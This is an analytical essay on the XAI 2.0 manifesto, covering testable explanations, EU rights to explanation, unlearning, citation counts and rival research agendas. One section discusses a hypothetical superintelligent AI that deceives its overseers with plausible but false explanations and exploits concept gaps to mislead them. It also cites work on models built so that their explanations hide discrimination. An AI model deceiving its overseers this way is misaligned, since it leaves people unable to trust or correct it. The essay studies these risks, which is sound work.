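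A loan refusal can serve as an example. Suppose the bank tells an applicant, "With €300 more monthly income, you would have got the loan." If *f* is the model, *x* the application and *x′* the same application with €300 more income, the bank is claiming that

*f*(*x*) = refuse and *f*(*x′*) = accept.

An auditor can run the same version of the model on *x′*. If the result is still a refusal, the explanation is false. No test could disprove "We considered your overall financial profile", because it is compatible with any result. "Income was the most important factor" is testable only if the bank states how it measures importance and against what baseline.

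A true explanation can still mislead. The bank's statement may pass the test even if a different postcode would also have secured the loan and the bank mentioned only the less embarrassing change. The auditor therefore needs to be able to ask new questions as well as check the bank's answer. Even from many such questions, the auditor would learn only how the model's outputs depend on its inputs. Two models can give identical answers in every test and still work differently inside, so claims about a model's inner workings need other tests, such as changing its internal activations.

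Falsifiability addresses only part of the worry about reality drift. People can check an explanation's predictions even if they cannot follow the whole process behind it. But an explanation that predicts familiar cases correctly may still fail in new ones, and people may trust it most where nobody has tested it.

### Deception by people and by AI systems

Problem 3.8.3 concerns people who use explanations to deceive. Longo and colleagues give the example of employers who discriminate against job applicants and avoid detection by giving explanations that are just plausible enough. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 how to build a discriminatory model whose LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless. Longo and colleagues hope that concept-based explanations will help to expose manipulated inputs, but they concede that people can manipulate explanations too. An outside auditor who chooses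 the tests would be harder to fool than one who relies on the employer's explanations.

Problem 3.8.4 concerns deception by a superintelligent AI system. Longo and colleagues assume that nothing limits the design of future systems, which might then become too capable for people to understand. At worst, cooperative systems would do their work well and tell people "comforting fairytales" about it. A hostile system could exploit the gap between human concepts and its own to mislead people. If people relied on explanations alone for their safety, it could gain almost without limit. Mathematical proof of good behaviour might not help either, because some systems may be impossible to verify.

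The argument relies heavily on the assumption of no limits. Real systems face physical limits, and people can choose designs that are easier to check. No method can verify every possible program, but it may still be possible to verify one built for that purpose. Still, the practical conclusion needs only the weaker premise that explanations can be wrong without anyone noticing. Longo and colleagues conclude that explainability should be one safety tool among several, and that people should hold back from building superintelligent systems unless there are solid reasons to believe the systems share human values. They do not say what the other tools should be or what would count as a solid reason. This is a serious gap because they have just questioned explanation and formal verification, two of the most likely sources of such reasons.

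### Explanation, contestability and power

In problem 3.9.3, Longo and colleagues argue that a true explanation can leave an unfair decision unchanged. If a bank refuses a loan because the applicant has no landline, it can explain the refusal perfectly, but the applicant still has no loan and no reason to think the rule is fair. They call for adding contestability and justification. Contestability means that the applicant can take a challenge to someone able to change the decision. Justification means that the bank must show that its decision was lawful, fair and free of discrimination and manipulation.

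They argue that even both together would not remove the imbalance, because each applicant can only react after the decision. The bank chose the inputs and can see everyone's results, while a single applicant sees one refusal and may never discover that it is part of a pattern.

Longo and colleagues therefore propose participative design, in which the people affected by a system, especially vulnerable ones, help to make the key decisions about it. In the bank example, people without landlines or their representatives could object to the rule before the bank refused anyone. They model this on environmental impact assessments and workers' participation in business decisions. A company can consult people and then ignore them, unless those people have legal power, as workers sometimes do. In Germany, for example, an employer generally needs the works council's agreement, or a ruling from a conciliation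 board, to introduce technology that monitors employees. Longo and colleagues do not say whether participants should have a comparable power to block a system.

### Legal rights to an explanation

EU law has moved towards contestability since the manifesto appeared. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. Her credit score was in fact good, according to the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that the credit agency had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by not giving her meaningful information about the logic of the decision. The court responsible for enforcing that finding then asked the EU Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

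The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, but it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. An auditor can test that kind of claim. A company that cites trade secrets must give the disputed information to a supervisory authority or court, which weighs the secrets against the customer's rights.

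According to the press release, the explanation is meant to let the customer understand and challenge the decision. This is close to the contestability that Longo and colleagues want, but less than the justification they want, because a company can accurately describe how it used someone's data without showing that the use was fair.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (European Commission AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). They make the request to the deployer, the organisation that used the system. The right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be one of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, excluding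 those for critical infrastructure. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the leasing federation Leaseurope notes, so the right covers the loan example in principle.

The Article 86 right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide one. The research programme AlgoSoc concludes that it matters only when the GDPR gives no such right. The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 should mainly help when a person makes the final decision using an AI system's output. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that these explanations, too, must let people challenge decisions.

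Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but it is less clear whether anyone can use it yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) kept that date but postponed the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk, and the main duties attached to them, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a chapter that was not postponed, but it depends on the "high-risk" label. Under the same regulation, if a high-risk system is already on the market before the postponed rules apply, the Act generally covers its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this would exclude most systems in use today, at least for now. For a fully automated refusal, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

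### Forgetting and originality

The GDPR also gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. This is hard to apply to a trained model, which does not store each person's data in a separate place (problem 3.9.2). Longo and colleagues suggest retraining the model step by step to avoid outputs close to the data that should be erased. They also suggest using explanations to find which data influenced an output and to check that the unlearning worked. But a model may still retain information it has stopped producing. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that storing "unlearned" language models at lower numerical precision, a routine way to save memory, brought back much of the supposedly forgotten information.

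Problem 3.9.1 covers who should count as the author of AI-generated work and whether that work copies anyone else's. Longo and colleagues want lawmakers and engineers to rethink authorship, and they expect explanations to help by identifying the training examples that most influenced an output. But a picture may be slightly influenced by thousands of paintings without reproducing any of them, and a court would still have to decide how much borrowing is too much. Longo and colleagues also mention watermarks, which are hidden signals that developers build into a model's output. A watermark can help show that a machine produced a text, but it does not identify the writers whose work the machine learned from.

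## How the manifesto has been cited, used and disputed

Researchers often cite the XAI 2.0 manifesto, but there is little sign that they use it as a plan of work. Two 2026 critiques of the field raise many of the same problems without mentioning it.

### Citation counts

The paper by Longo and colleagues had 311 citations in Scopus and 217 in Web of Science at the start of 2026, according to the repository of the University of Milano-Bicocca. Both databases cover only selected journals and conference proceedings. Web of Science has stricter selection criteria, so it omits some citing papers that Scopus includes.

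Rankless (2026), a website that uses the open database OpenAlex, listed only 172 citations of the manifesto in June 2026 because it leaves out citing papers that have not yet been cited themselves. This excludes many recent papers, which greatly affects the count for a work published in 2024. The aggregator Paperguide showed 372 citations in August 2026, but it does not name its database, so its figure can't be used to measure how much the total has grown since January.

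Altmetric, which tracks attention to research, listed 50 publications citing the manifesto in July 2024. About eighteen months later, Scopus listed 311. The change of database does not explain the rise, because Altmetric's figure came from Dimensions, which covers more journals than Scopus. The manifesto still has far fewer citations than the best-known review in the same journal, by Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, which has been cited several thousand times since 2020. Javier Del Ser and Francisco Herrera co-wrote both papers.

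These totals don't show how the citing papers use the manifesto. A paper may cite it only to support a passing remark that AI systems are hard to understand, or may take one of the 28 problems as its subject. In 2015 Marco Valenzuela, Vu Ha and Oren Etzioni classified about 450 citations between computational linguistics papers and judged that the citing paper used or extended the earlier work in about 15% of cases. At that rate, about 45 of the 311 papers would have used or extended the manifesto. The true number could be lower, since a list of open problems provides no method or dataset to reuse. The totals may also include self-citations by the manifesto's 19 authors.

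### An essay that the manifesto cites

"Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!" came out in 2023, before the manifesto, so it criticises the field in general. In it, Timo Freiesleben and Gunnar König complain that researchers propose explanation methods without saying what the methods are for, and offer attractive heatmaps as evidence that they work. They want researchers to choose a purpose first and design a test to match it.

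Longo and colleagues respond to part of this complaint in problem 3.7.3, on fitting explanations to different goals. But their proposal to let several attribution methods vote is open to the same criticism, because it assumes that the methods all address the same question. Freiesleben and König reject the search for a single best method because different methods address different questions.

Freiesleben and König also argue that not every XAI paper needs a study with people. If a method is meant to estimate how much a model's error grows when it loses access to a feature, a researcher can check that estimate by computation, and asking users whether they like it would add nothing. But a claim that the method helps doctors has to be tested with doctors. This position is more precise than the manifesto's general call for human testing, and it implies that a low rate of user studies is a problem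 only among papers that make claims about users.

Most surprisingly, they argue that an XAI method cannot really be wrong, because it computes whatever its definition prescribes. The mistake lies in what people conclude from the result. For instance, a feature that settles a model's output on its own can still have a Shapley value of 0, so it would be false to conclude from a correct value of 0 that the feature did not matter. This argument is compatible with problem 3.8.2, which asks for criteria for when an explanation is wrong, if the criteria apply to how the result is put into words, such as what a bank tells its customer, and not to the number itself. Longo and colleagues do not make that distinction.

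The essay challenges the assumption that neural networks happen to learn the same concepts as people. In problem 3.5.2, Longo and colleagues hope to explain models through human concepts, but in 3.5.3 they fear that models will use concepts nobody can grasp. They suggest no test for which of these applies to a given model.

### Rival agendas

The closest rival to the manifesto is *Position*, which appeared in July 2026 at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. In it, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that XAI researchers have worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before deciding what an explanation should achieve and how to tell whether it does.

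To support this, they had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 XAI papers from three machine-learning conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined explainability and 11% included a user study. The team checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, which suggests the answers are generally reliable, but the sample is too small to show how reliable any one percentage is. The 11% figure for user studies is much higher than the 0.7% that Suh and colleagues found in their far wider keyword search.

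Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used XAI methods. About three-quarters had found the methods at least moderately helpful, but 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. More had chosen a method because it was easy to implement (53%) than because rigorous research supported it (29%). The sample is small, and the team acknowledges that people who like explanations may have been more willing to answer. The survey still provides a kind of evidence that Longo and colleagues did not collect.

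The two agendas share much of their content but differ in their priorities. Moshkovitz and colleagues name four challenges: defining the aim of an explanation, specifying the properties it needs, evaluating it, and connecting it to action. The first three correspond roughly to problems in the manifesto. But Moshkovitz and colleagues want the field to put less effort into new methods until it has better foundations. The manifesto has a category on improving methods and does not rank its problems, so a researcher who designs a new heatmap method can claim to be following it.

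One objection to putting foundations first is that deep learning succeeded before anyone had a theory of it. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning's progress could be measured by the accuracy of its predictions, whereas XAI has no clear measure of progress. This is true of explanations in general but less so of explanations made for a specific task. For example, when Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with a simpler classifier, one clearly performed better. This supports Moshkovitz and colleagues' further recommendation to judge explanations by how well they serve a particular task.

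They also offer a checklist of five questions for judging a paper. One is whether any experiment could refute the paper's main claim, which turns the manifesto's demand for falsifiability into a question reviewers can use. They cite as a model the "sanity checks" that Julius Adebayo and colleagues published in 2018. In one check, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and made the heatmap again. If the heatmap hardly changed, it could not have been showing what the network had learned, and some popular methods failed this test.

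For the last of the four challenges, action, Moshkovitz and colleagues want the designers of an explanation to specify what it lets someone change and who has the authority to change it. A developer who spots a fault can retrain the model, but a doctor who spots the same fault may only be able to report it. Longo and colleagues discuss what rejected applicants can do with an explanation and how developers can repair a model, but they say little about people in the doctor's position.

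Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go further in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, proposing to replace much of the field. They criticize post-hoc explanations meant to build users' trust, arguing that an explanation of a complex model cannot be both faithful to the model and simple enough for users to follow. They think more research on such explanations could deepen the confusion.

Part of this argument follows from their definitions. In their glossary, a model with a completely faithful and understandable explanation no longer counts as a black box, so any explanation of a black box must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. The dilemma is also weaker for explanations that claim less, such as the bank's statement about €300 more monthly income, which is easy to understand and can be exactly true of the model.

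Some of the evidence that Afroogh and colleagues cite also needs careful interpretation. They cite an experiment with 457 clinicians, whose diagnostic accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they saw a biased AI's advice with explanations. But the original study, published by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in 2023, also found that accuracy fell by 11.3 points when clinicians saw biased advice without explanations. The drop was therefore caused by the biased advice, and the explanations did not prevent it.

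Afroogh and colleagues want AI systems to be tested and certified by experts rather than explained. They compare this to paracetamol, which doctors have used for decades without fully understanding it, because trials showed that it works. The manifesto is partly compatible with this, since certification could be one of the other safety tools that Longo and colleagues leave unnamed. But certification does not replace explanation for everyone. Like a drug trial, it can show that a system works in most cases, but a rejected applicant wants to know what happened in their own case and may have a legal right to be told. Afroogh and colleagues also acknowledge that expert panels could cause delays and serve powerful interests.

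A third agenda, the *XAIxArts Manifesto* (2025), grew out of a 2024 workshop on explainable AI for the arts. It objects to the field's focus on technical function and productivity, which the other two agendas share with the XAI 2.0 manifesto. In most of the 28 problems, explanations are a means to better or fairer decisions. A musician who uses a model to find unexpected sounds has no correct answer to compare them with, so testing whether an explanation improves accuracy would make little sense. The XAI 2.0 manifesto calls for explanations suited to different fields, but it has no measure of success for a field like music.

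Neither of the two 2026 papers cites the manifesto, so their arguments apply to it only where it does what they criticise. The omission is not evidence against the manifesto's contents, but it suggests that, two years on, researchers could write a broad account of XAI's problems without feeling they had to respond to it.

### The World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence

The manifesto's influence might be easiest to see at the annual conference that Longo founded. Guidotti, Schmid and Longo (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, collect the 96 papers that the 2025 meeting in Istanbul accepted from 224 submissions. Guidotti and Longo both co-wrote the manifesto. The table compares the manifesto's nine categories with the closest of the 20 topics in the proceedings. The match is approximate, and some topics would fit more than one category.

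| Category in the manifesto | Closest topics in the 2025 proceedings |
|---|---|
| Explanations for new types of AI | Generative AI |
| Improving current methods | Feature importance; concept-based explanation; uncertainty |
| Clarifying concepts | None |
| Evaluation | Benchmarks and evaluation measures |
| Human-centredness | Human-centred explanation (two topics); counterfactuals; actionable explanation |
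| Multi-dimensionality | Privacy and fairness in trustworthy AI |
| Adjusting explanations | Healthcare; finance and law; scientific discovery |
| Negative impact | None, though work on joint decisions by people and AI comes close |
| Societal impact | Legal frameworks, in part |

The technical categories have many matching topics, but clarifying concepts and negative impact have no topic of their own. Individual papers may still cover them under other topics.

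For the 2026 meeting in Fortaleza, Brazil, Ferreira (2025), in *CFP*, invited work in seven areas: technical methods, ethics, psychology, social questions, law, safety and security, and applications. These are disciplines more than problems, so they fit the manifesto's call for cooperation better than they fit its nine categories. ADAPT (2026), an Irish research centre, reports that the meeting accepted 18 special sessions. The healthcare session included work on ultrasound images, cervical cell samples and detecting pain in newborn babies. All of this could come under problem 3.7.2, on fitting explanations to different fields, but that problem is broad enough to cover almost any applied paper.

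This overlap does not show that the manifesto influenced the conference. The conference had similar aims before the preprint appeared. The same people helped write the manifesto and run the conference, so their interests would probably show up in both even if neither had affected the other. Some of the topics are also popular elsewhere. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' sample of papers from other conferences, 31% dealt with concept-based explanations, and some of those predated the manifesto.

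Better evidence would be a session whose organisers gave one of the 28 problems as their reason for holding it, or a neglected topic that grew soon after the manifesto drew attention to it. Negative impact was a good candidate for such growth, but it still had no topic of its own in 2025.

### Follow-up by the authors

By the end of 2025, Longo had published no second edition of the manifesto and no report on progress with its problems. Some of his later research follows its suggestions. At the Istanbul meeting, he and Giulia Vilone compared argumentation graphs with decision trees as simplified stand-ins for neural networks. The manifesto recommends computational argumentation in problem 3.5.1, but the two were continuing work they had published in 2023. Longo has also founded Ireland's first Centre for Explainable AI, according to NOVA IMS, although nothing connects the centre to the manifesto.

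The shared knowledge platform and common glossary that Longo and colleagues proposed in problem 3.6.2 appear to have remained proposals. The field has not adopted a common glossary, and Afroogh and colleagues had to write their own in 2026, which defines explainable AI as post-hoc explanation only. Moshkovitz and colleagues also reserve the term for post-hoc methods. A small decision tree therefore counts as explainable AI in the manifesto but not in either later paper.
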